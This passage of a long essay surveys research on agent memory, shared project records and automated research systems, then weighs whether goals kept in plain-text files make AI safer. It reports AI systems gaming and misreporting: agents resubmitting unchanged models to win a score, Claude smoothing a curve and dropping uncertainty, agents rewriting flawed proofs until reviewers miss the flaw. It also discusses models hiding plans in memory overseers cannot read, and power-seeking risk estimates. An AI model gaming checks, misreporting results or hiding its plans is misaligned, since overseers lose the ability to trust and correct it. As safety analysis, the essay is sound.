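More than 60,000 public repositories contain a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which gives coding agents an overview of the code and instructions for working on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose popular repositories have no such files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written them. Four combinations of agent and model tried the tasks: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

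The table compares each kind of file with no file at all.

| File | Change in tasks solved | Chance of a difference this large if the file had no effect | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 87% | +20% |
| Written by a model, new tasks | −2% | 37% | +23% |
| Written by developers, new tasks | +2.4% | 21% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is distinguishable from chance, but the developers' files outperformed the models' files by a statistically significant margin. Only Claude Code did not benefit from the developers' files.

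The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But the overviews didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it, although the harness had already loaded it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements the README doesn't already cover.

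This is solid evidence against routinely adding overviews, at least for Python, the only language tested. Each agent tried each task only once, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Another 2026 paper, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, cites an earlier study in which such files made Codex agents more efficient, though that study didn't control for how the text reached the agent.

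The result is weaker evidence about long projects, because each task was a single repair or new feature and no agent needed findings from an earlier session. An overview mostly repeats what an agent can find by reading the code. The notes in *Handoff Debt*, which roughly halved a successor's work, described things the successor couldn't learn from the code, such as which test had failed.

### Notes that carry lessons from task to task

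*Continual Learning Bench* (2026), or CL-Bench, comes closer to a long project. Agents do a sequence of related tasks, and the earlier tasks contain lessons that are useful in later ones. Each system goes through the sequence twice, once keeping what it has learned and once starting each task afresh, according to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, an online digest of the research. The difference between the two scores measures learning separately from ability. The tasks include software engineering, signal processing and disease outbreaks, and the models include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

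Keeping earlier tasks in the context window worked better than specialised memory systems. Agents often drew overly broad conclusions from the latest task or failed to reuse what they had already learned. This suggests that existing notes are a poor substitute for experience, but not necessarily that experience has to change the weights, since keeping tasks in context doesn't change them either. However, this method stops working when the window is full.

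Anthropic then used one part of CL-Bench to study notes in more detail in *The components of agent memory* (November 2026). Claude answers a series of questions by searching a database. After each question, it learns the right answer and may write a note. The next question goes to a new session, which can read only the saved notes. 박정환 (2026) gives the average scores in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, a Korean account of the work.

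| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | About 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |

Notes raised Opus 5's score on this task by about 0.26, nearly three times the gain from replacing it with Opus 5.5 when neither model had notes. But with notes, the three models scored almost the same. This could reflect the limit of what the task allows or the limit of what notes can carry, and the figures don't show which.

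The content of the notes also matters. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the same work, describes how the notes changed from model to model. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began marking which facts it had checked. Opus 5 usually recorded a rule, how it knew the rule was right, and a warning about mistakes it had made along the way. Sonnet 4.6 also read its notes less than half the time before answering. When prompted to read them first and test its explanations for wrong answers, it nearly doubled its score. Much of its poor memory therefore came from not using the notes it had.

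Anthropic also gave models a folder for notes while they played *Pokémon Red*, a long video game in which players earn badges by defeating a series of opponents. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one badge after about 10,000 steps, and 413 files containing nearly a million characters of notes. Claude Fable 5 had four badges, and ten files containing about 43,000 characters. Sonnet 3.7, the older model, had recorded every battle, item and character, and most of this soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 kept its plans and the rules it had worked out, and left out facts that were always on the screen.

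Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have played better with either set of notes, so all four badges can't be attributed to the tidy folder. Some of its rules may also have been wrong. After seven failed attempts to catch one creature, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It recorded the change as a technique, although one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

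### When notes make the work worse

Outdated notes can do more harm than having no memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only ever added to its notes then scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31, because it had to look at the current facts. In the invented study, the note "high learning rates make the runs collapse" becomes outdated after the repair in session 95.

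Other notes are wrong from the start. In *Pokémon Red*, the player has to cross a mountain through a cave, with the entrance in the west and the exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier route. Claude used a building beside the entrance as a landmark but recorded it as being on the eastern side. On leaving the building, Claude therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and updated its notes to match. It fell off the ledge three times, and 机器之心 reports that it misread at least one fall as proof that it had gone too far west. It eventually walked back to the previous city, and that run never got past the mountain.

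The researchers then ran the same folder through "dreaming", Anthropic's process for reviewing memories between sessions. Claude compared the notes with the transcript, found the error and corrected it. With the new note it went back through the cave and, Qubit reports, reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. In this one favourable example, Claude needed the transcript because the notes agreed with one another, so rereading them alone would not have revealed the error.

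Agents can also fail to find a correct note. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a result from Continual-ARC, a test in which puzzles come back after a while. One system had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it selected six notes for the agent before seeing the puzzle. The selection included the right rule only 40 of the 154 times it was available. Group B had a similar problem with its documentation, and better search could fix some of it without changing the weights.

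Instructions about what to record can also backfire. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to note only their failures in the database task, both lost most of the benefit of notes. Strong models did better when they decided what to keep, which is inconvenient for a researcher who wants tidy, predictable records.

### How far can better notes go?

Anthropic's largest experiment used about 350,000 documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought. They totalled roughly 420 million tokens, seven times the size of the invented study's record. Opus 5 agents spent up to 128 sessions building a wiki of linked pages that summarised the documents, and checking the wiki's claims against them. Anthropic then graded answers to 25 questions on how many of the required points they covered.

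| What the agent could use | Points covered |
|---|---|
| Wiki built in 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki built in 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original documents | 53% |
| Search and the wiki built in 128 sessions | 61% |

The wiki kept improving as the agents put more work into it, which fits the view that understanding can accumulate in notes. But after 128 sessions, it was still slightly less useful by itself than a search of the originals. Using both did best and, according to 机器之心, also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. With only 25 questions, small differences between the methods could be noise.

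A wiki was most useful when an answer depended on several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required several documents, agents with a wiki scored 87 per cent and agents with only search scored 73. On another legal task, where most answers were in a single document, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case, Claude turned ten documents into a wiki 1.77 times as long as the originals. In another, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other, and the resulting brief covered only 41 of the 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude study the failure and rewrite the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, which improved the result.

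More of the raw record doesn't always help either. The software developer theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports that giving agents a search tool for past session transcripts didn't help on software tasks when they already had other sources of context. The post gives no figures, but theahura had built a product around the opposite belief, which makes the result more credible. In ordinary software work, the code and its history may already contain most of what matters. The transcript is more valuable when a note is wrong, as it was at the mountain, or when a failed experiment left no trace in the final code.

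Researchers are still working out how to measure what an agent carries over from one task to the next. *AgentCL* (2026) builds sequences in which earlier solutions or evidence are reusable later, because an ordinary series of tasks may offer nothing to reuse. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* criticises tests that treat memory as a fixed collection, since these can't show what happens as an agent reorganises or forgets what it has stored. Anthropic's definition of agent memory excludes changes to the weights, so the systems it described in November 2026 learn between sessions by rewriting text.

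Most of the failures in these experiments happened because a note was wrong, outdated, missing or hard to find. Better checking and search should reduce these failures, and stronger models already write and use notes more sensibly. We would expect this if notes were enough, so the argument that some knowledge must be stored in a model's weights looks weaker for projects of a few months than it did when Patel wrote.

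These tasks hardly test Byrnes's argument, which makes it harder to dismiss. A database has a structure that somebody designed, and the legal questions have answers in the documents. None of the tasks requires an agent to invent a concept in month one, build another on it in month two, and notice in month three that the first was a mistake. A fairer test would be to train one copy of a model further on a real project's record, let another copy read and search that record, and compare what they choose to try next.

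## How far have shared written records carried open-ended research?

The agents that built the C compiler and the cosmology solver could check their work against a trusted program. Most research has no such program. An experiment can show that one method scored higher than another, but it may take months to learn whether the score means anything, and longer to learn whether the question was a good one.

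Several groups have carried out research through many short model runs that share a written record, and some of the results have impressed experts. The worst failures came mostly from poor judgement, which a persistent agent using the same model would probably share. Lost or neglected information caused some of the other failures.

### Research with a score to raise

The simplest shared record is a library of earlier papers. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a server where teams of AI agents post papers and search for one another's. One team, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote 40 papers in a row. Before writing each one, it read five papers from its own library and five from outside. Schmidgall and Moor set the research direction, which was finding better ways to prompt a small model, gpt-4o mini, to solve the 500 maths problems in the MATH-500 test.

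The small model's accuracy rose from 70.2 to 78.2 per cent over the 40 papers, and teams that could read earlier papers improved more than teams that couldn't. Three teams working in parallel and sharing papers made faster progress and got slightly further, but used more computing power for each improvement. Some of the gain is probably luck, because a score on 500 problems has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way, and the best of 40 such scores tends to overstate how well its method works. Luck doesn't explain all of the gain, though, since the winning method also raised scores on other tests by an average of 3.3 per cent.

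Anthropic's automated alignment researchers used stronger models and stricter checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, starting a fresh session for each attempt. Each agent had a memory file listing its past attempts and their scores. All five also shared a literature survey, a forum with the results and code of every attempt, and a leaderboard.

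In each session, an agent read the record, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before it saw any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that achieves 40 per cent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third has a geometric mean of zero, so an agent gains nothing by improving on only the easy benchmarks.

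For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the open-ended test conversations. However, they may have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. All ten models scored lower on this, some by around 10 to 12 percentage points, although each drop was within the margin of error.

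Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

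The shared record seems to have helped. In the sycophancy work, the agents achieved 23.3 per cent of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1 per cent without it. Removing the literature survey lowered the figure from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. But each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for much of these differences.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Lost memory can't explain this, because the agents knew they were resubmitting the same model. A persistent agent trying to maximize the same score would have had the same incentive.

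People had chosen the behaviours, the benchmarks and the rules, so this work was closer to the compiler project than to open-ended research. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions where success is hard to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents working on such questions could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

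### A record shared by 200 short runs

A scientist gives Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, a dataset and a broad objective rather than a single score to improve, and the system works alone for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu et al., *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, it starts up to ten short tasks that analyse the data or search the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a structured record, called a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it carries out 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature searches, and reads 1,500 papers.

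Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries from these runs and count four of them as new contributions. The other three reproduced findings that Kosmos had not seen. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by repeating analyses or looking for support in the literature.

| Kind of statement | Share the scientists found accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
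| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a run of 20 cycles did about six months of their own work. Mitchener and colleagues also made a rougher estimate by allowing 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses, which comes to about 707 hours, or four working months. This second estimate counts everything Kosmos read and ran, but a good researcher would have skipped many of those papers.

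The scientists also reported that the number of valuable findings kept growing up to 20 cycles, the most that Mitchener and colleagues tested. This fits the idea that the record kept some 200 short tasks directed at one objective, but a set of unrelated tasks would also produce more findings the longer it continued.

The interpretations may have been inaccurate because the record held only summaries, which left out details needed to combine the results, or because of poor judgement. In one study, the problem looks more like judgement. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, and found the same main pattern as the original researchers. It then ruled out the explanation that the brains were making certain molecules from scratch. That would have required measurements over time, but the dataset contained only levels at one moment. Kosmos had the dataset throughout,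 so an agent working in one unbroken session could easily have made the same mistake.

### A mathematician and a physicist in charge

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workspace where agents store their reports, code and failed attempts in shared files. A mathematician first discusses the problem with a coordinating agent and approves the goals. That agent then opens several workstreams, each with its own coordinator, which can start further agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The number of agents therefore depends on the problem.

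The topologist Marc Lackenby used it to settle a question in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group, a type of algebraic structure, by listing some of its elements and the equations they satisfy. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which deleting any one equation makes the group infinite.

The system opened one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. Agents searching for counterexamples found two descriptions without the property, but this didn't settle the question because the same groups might have other descriptions with it. Their coordinator was ready to finish with a narrower conjecture when a reviewing agent found a way to prove the original claim, and the workstream pursued that proof instead. A reviewer later found a gap in the proof. Lackenby saw how to fill it, and the system wrote out a complete proof that the answer is yes.

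This is a small but real example of noticing that the direction should change. The suggestion came from a reviewer rather than the agent leading the work, so the project did not need a single agent throughout. It still relied on Lackenby, who thinks the system works best for people who already know the field. Zheng and colleagues selected this case as a success, and report that some other users found the system less useful.

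The system can also work without a person. In a test of very hard maths problems with a 48-hour limit, it solved 48 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the underlying model in an ordinary harness. It also used more computing power, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the shared files and reviews.

Sometimes an agent that can't repair a flawed proof keeps rewriting it until the reviewing agents no longer detect the flaw. This is a failure of judgement by both the writer and the reviewers. The reviewing agents persist from one round to the next, which may make the problem worse. A new reviewer that hadn't seen the earlier versions might be harder to convince, though it could also miss the flaw.

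Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, kept much closer control of a two-week calculation in December 2025. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations give nonsense at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He chose a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student because he was confident that he could solve it himself and check every step. He limited himself to giving Claude Opus 4.5 text prompts and didn't edit its files.

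Schwartz first had Claude and models from two other companies draft plans, then merged them into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a separate file for each task's results and each stage's summary. It read its earlier summary at the start of each task and revised the plan as it learned more. Schwartz found this enormously helpful, because the model works better with information it can look up than with information it has to keep in context. The project used 36 million tokens, more than half as many as the invented 300-session study.

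Some of Claude's errors came from losing track of earlier work. It said it was ready for the second stage after doing only seven of the 14 tasks in the first. While writing the paper, it kept leaving out results it had already obtained. Schwartz therefore told it to go through the task files one by one before each new section, and it often found formulas in the draft that didn't match its own notes. The files contained what Claude needed, but it had to be told to read them. Having written notes wasn't always enough either, since Claude kept going back to textbook conventions after recording that the project used different ones.

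Claude's worst errors had little to do with memory. The paper's central formula was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system, and all the later results depended on it. Schwartz took hours to find the mistake, but Claude could correct it after a short prompt. Claude also dropped one source of uncertainty from a graph because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. It couldn't identify which standard cross-checks to run until Schwartz named them. He had two other models check the calculations, and in a few places all three missed the same terms.

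The finished paper contains a new theorem, and Schwartz says other physicists are using it. He estimates the work would have taken him three to five months alone. He thinks models have plenty of creativity but lack *taste*, the sense of which ideas are likely to lead somewhere. Anthropic, which published his account on its science blog, also warns that models can make up results and get stuck on problems a specialist would find trivial.

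### Six days on an unanswered question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents do without an expert like Schwartz or Lackenby. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was whether changes to a model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect a drop in accuracy on new data in a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credit for experiments to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

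The setup was fairly close to a persistent agent. One main agent ran each project, started helpers as needed, and kept a log and project files. The harness compacted the agent's context when it filled up. People fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day (included in the six days), and asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no advice on the research.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the original authors. One agent also found that training a model to adopt the style of a badly behaved model didn't make it behave badly more generally, a result its reviewer found interesting. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures, and the last column of the table gives the most likely cause of each, based on their account.

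| Failure | What happened | Lost continuity or weak judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sense of what makes research publishable | Both agents drew large conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets | Judgement |
| Uncreative response to criticism | They added caveats and narrowed their claims when reviewers found basic flaws | Judgement |
| No return to the beginning | One agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then never changed its basic approach in the days that remained | Judgement, perhaps made worse by continuity |
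| Poor use of time and money | Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent | Judgement, because they could check the budget at any time |
| Drift from instructions | They exceeded the page limit and ignored rules about how long to explore | Partly lost continuity, because compaction weakened the instructions |

The reviews from the agents' own AI reviewers are good evidence that judgement was the main problem. In fifteen rounds, the reviewers never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the objections that the original authors raised later. The agents had this criticism but gave serious and minor points about equal weight, and they relied too heavily on one lenient outside tool that had recommended acceptance.

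A software fault provided some evidence about continuity by repeatedly crashing sessions. After each crash, the agent had to start again from its project files and a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference between the two runs in the quality of the papers or the kinds of failure. The run with 14 resets received the lower score, but it also had a different question and reviewer, so the comparison is weak.

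They also repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, whose harness had the model reread its instructions from a file on every turn. The agent still ran experiments that were too small and submitted a draft with badly formatted figures and no appendices. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. Rereading the instructions evidently didn't improve its judgement about how to plan the work.

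Some of the coauthors think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. If so, more continuity would have been the wrong remedy. The agents could have started helpers with empty contexts, but they rarely used them to begin again. A fresh session given only the data and the question might have found a better approach, but nobody tried this systematically.

The experiment covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, two sets of authors rejected the papers for specific reasons that other experts can check, and an agent with a different model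 and harness failed in much the same way.

### OpenAI's research intern and the longest runs

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an arrangement in which people decide what needs doing and several agents each take a limited piece of the work. That is close to Drexler's picture of research as a set of bounded services, with people coordinating them. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions, which people did in every project in this section whose origins are documented in detail.

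None of these projects ran for months without human direction. DeepScientist, a system from September 2025, reportedly had the longest run, working from a store of earlier findings for about a month. Schwartz's calculation took two weeks, and he checked and corrected it throughout. Chen and colleagues ran two teams of 12 agents for a week each, one on a 32-billion-parameter model and the other on a 72-billion-parameter model. Both teams reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour simultaneously, but they could use automated safety audits to check whether each attempt had worked. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had six days and no such check, and they settled on their final approach by the end of the first day or soon after.

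## If the goal is written in the files, is the whole system an agent?

No single session built Carlini's C compiler, but his loop of fresh sessions kept working towards it for two weeks. Suppose someone ran a similar loop on the invented study for three months without intervening. Each session would read the goal and plan, do some work, update the plan and stop. If the runs collapsed in session 40, later sessions would try something else and still work towards an answer about the training method.

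Soares's definition of wanting covers only behaviour, so by that definition that loop wants the answer. A critic can therefore argue that there was never a choice between a project record and a persistent agent, because the loop is a persistent agent with its memory on disk. The critic can add that a continuous agent's history is also stored between calls, so the two differ only in how much text carries over and who selected it.

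The critic is right that the whole system behaves like an agent. It is harder to say whether the files are part of that agent's mind. Philosophers have debated a similar question about a person's notebook since 1998. For someone running a project, it matters more which part of the system holds the goal, because changing the goal means changing that part.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks there too.

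Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does the same job for him as memory does for her. They reject the view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, because it adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does. They say that nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

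They also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. The two men differ only in their notebooks, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that a belief can be partly outside the head.

Otto's position is much like that of a session that starts empty. The table applies the four features that Clark and Chalmers say make his notebook a clear case.

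| Feature | Otto | Fresh sessions with a project record |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without checking the notebook when it is relevant | The harness loads the goal file every time, but instances may never open other notes |
| Easy access | He always has it with him | Easy for the goal file; an instance has to search for the rest |
| Automatic trust | He accepts what he finds | Usually the same, unless the prompt tells the instance to check |
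| Earlier endorsement | He consciously accepted each fact before writing it down | A researcher or another instance wrote the entry, and nobody knows whether an instance consciously accepts anything |

Clark and Chalmers call the last feature debatable as a requirement. The goal file does well on the other three, but much of the remaining record does not. A decision log that no session opens is like an address book whose owner usually forgets to check it, and Clark and Chalmers think such a book counts less clearly as part of what its owner believes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes in Anthropic's database task would also do badly, because the model read them less than half the time.

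Clark and Chalmers's argument is about beliefs, and a goal is closer to a desire. They mention extended desires only in passing, in an example of a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. But the reasoning seems to apply to goals too. If the researchers replace the question in the task file after session 180, the next instance pursues a different question with the same weights, much as Twin Otto walks to a different street.

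The comparison is also weaker because only Otto uses his notebook, while Carlini had 16 instances working on one repository. The instances could just as well be compared to 16 colleagues sharing a filing cabinet. The researchers depend on the repository too, so by the same criteria it might be part of their minds. The notebook argument could therefore show that a project record is part of some thinking system without showing which one.

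### The pencil and the shovel

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* gives the standard objection, which is that Otto's close connection to his notebook (coupling) doesn't make the notebook a part (a constituent) of his thinking. They call the mistake of inferring one from the other the coupling-constitution fallacy. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, quotes the joke they use against him, in which a pencil thinks that 2+2=4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician."

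Shapiro, reviewing their work, explains the objection by comparing the task file to a shovel. A person may be unable to dig a hole without a shovel, but their muscles don't extend into it. Similarly, an instance may be unable to continue the study without the task file, but the instance does all the thinking.

Philosophers haven't settled this, partly because they disagree about what makes any process cognitive. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind and lists the lack of a criterion for the cognitive as one of the two main criticisms of it, alongside the coupling-constitution fallacy. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy, but they add that thinking extends across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its activity with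 meanings. On one reading, a loop whose sessions check and correct earlier notes comes closer to meeting this condition than a loop that only adds to them. After the Bun port, for example, nobody went back to a temporary value, although its comment was clear.

Even if Adams and Aizawa are right, the critic's point about the loop still holds. A person and a shovel are still a system that digs holes, and anyone can stop the digging by taking the shovel away. The loop can steer a project for months whether or not any thinking happens in its files, so the whole system is a persistent agent in the behavioural sense.

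### Are goals in plain text safer?

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from much the same view and drew an optimistic conclusion. They define a *language agent* as a language model together with files that list its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. A program determines how the model uses each file. In the published version, they note that their argument doesn't need the listed beliefs and desires to be real, as long as the system behaves as though they were.

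The main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant had a written backstory and a growing list of memories. The model rated the memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the next day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day the whole town was discussing his chances.

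Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with systems that learn a goal from rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the brick over instead. In another, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them even when it had more keys than chests. A language agent can be given its goal as a sentence, and a good language model wouldn't count a flipped brick as stacked or spare keys as useful.

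Their argument about hidden plans applies most directly to long projects. Suppose the model inside a language agent had goals of its own. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so the model could pursue a plan over many sessions only by storing something about the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the possible benefit with four estimates by Joe Carlsmith, who studies risks from advanced AI. Each estimate assumes that developers have built artificial general intelligence and that the statements above it in the table are true. The last two columns show their results if language agents reduce the first three probabilities by a lot or a little.

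| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Small reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that are very unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than equally capable ones that might | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
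| All four multiplied | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

The two results differ by a factor of almost 40, and no measurements support the reductions they assume. The table shows which steps the argument affects, but it is little help in estimating the size of the risk.

A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper objected that training can put goals into the weights before anyone builds the agent, because developers rate a model's behaviour over fairly long tasks. Kirk-Giannini replied that a model that answers thousands of unrelated prompts would face three hurdles. It would have to work out that a prompt came from a language agent, form a plan to manipulate that agent, and leave itself a note that it could find again but people couldn't.

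The first hurdle is largely gone, because prompts such as Carlini's make clear to the model that it is working as an agent. The third hurdle is also lower than it looked in 2023, because some memory, such as Codex's encrypted item, is no longer stored as text that a project's owners can read.

Another critic imagined a harness that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before acting, so that anyone reading the file would get the goal backwards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that people can still translate the file once they know how the harness uses it. That works for a harness because it is ordinary software. But the model also interprets the file, and nobody can look up its interpretation in the weights. One model might read "find out whether the method saves data" as an open question, and another might read it as a request to show that the method works.

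In 2024, the philosopher Inchul Yum raised a separate worry, that agents which are easy to direct are also easy to misuse. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that there may be a trade-off. He replies that many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, would come from better AI with or without language agents, and that Yum's list of bad outcomes omits loss of control. His reply seems fair, but it doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the harm.

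### Separate roles for proposing, choosing and acting

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler would also keep goals in prompts, but he would divide a large task into four stages so that no one system both plans and acts.

1. Several models receive the goal as a prompt and propose different plans.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans, which helps people choose one.
3. Agents with narrow tasks carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
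4. Separate systems monitor the results, and people use their reports to revise the plan.

Drexler allows the same very capable model to fill all of these roles. He has in mind large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning, management and auditing. After session 180 of the invented study, three sessions might each propose a next step and two more might look for flaws. The researchers would pick a proposal, and a new session would carry it out on one machine by the end of the day.

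This arrangement is still an agent by the behavioural definition, as a comment on Drexler's post points out. Companies, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals can be extremely hard to change. The commenter adds that people can also give a single agent a budget and a deadline. Both points are correct, so dividing the roles doesn't guarantee that the goal stays easy to change. But it does give people several points at which to reject a plan or stop a step, and Drexler's main claim is that this makes imperfect safety methods work better and failures less catastrophic.

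Another commenter calculated how little control comes from choosing among finished plans. Picking one of *n* plans conveys at most

log₂ *n*

bits of information about what the chooser wants. Picking one of eight conveys three bits. Even picking the best of four billion conveys only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a detailed plan takes up thousands of bytes. Everything else in the plan comes from the model that proposed it. If all eight plans for the study assume that the new method works, the researchers can't remove that assumption by picking one of them. They would have to rewrite the plan or give feedback over several rounds, which the commenter also recommends.

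### Four tests

Both arrangements behave like agents, so it helps to ask where each one stores its goal. Researchers could run four tests on the hypothetical study.

**Does the system work around obstacles?** If it stops the first time a run collapses, it isn't much of an agent. If it finds a way to continue, something is steering the project, but that doesn't show where the goal is held.

**If a person edits the goal file, does the system's behaviour change to match?** Researchers can test this by changing only the question in the task file, as in the earlier test based on Christiano's question about X and Y. They should also check the file after a few sessions, because an instance that can edit it might restore the old question.

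Replacing the model with one from another developer, while keeping the same files, can test where the project's goal comes from. If the project continues in the same direction, the text was probably enough to convey the goal. If the direction changes, part of the goal may have come from the old model's weights.

To test whether the old aim returns without the notes, the researchers delete the goal, the plan and the progress notes, then ask a new session what would be worth studying with the remaining code and data. If the session sets out to prove the 20 per cent saving again, the aim must have come from somewhere other than the deleted files.

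Much of the table below is prediction based on how the systems work, because nobody seems to have run all four on a project lasting months.

| Test | Loop of fresh sessions | Continuous agent |
|---|---|---|
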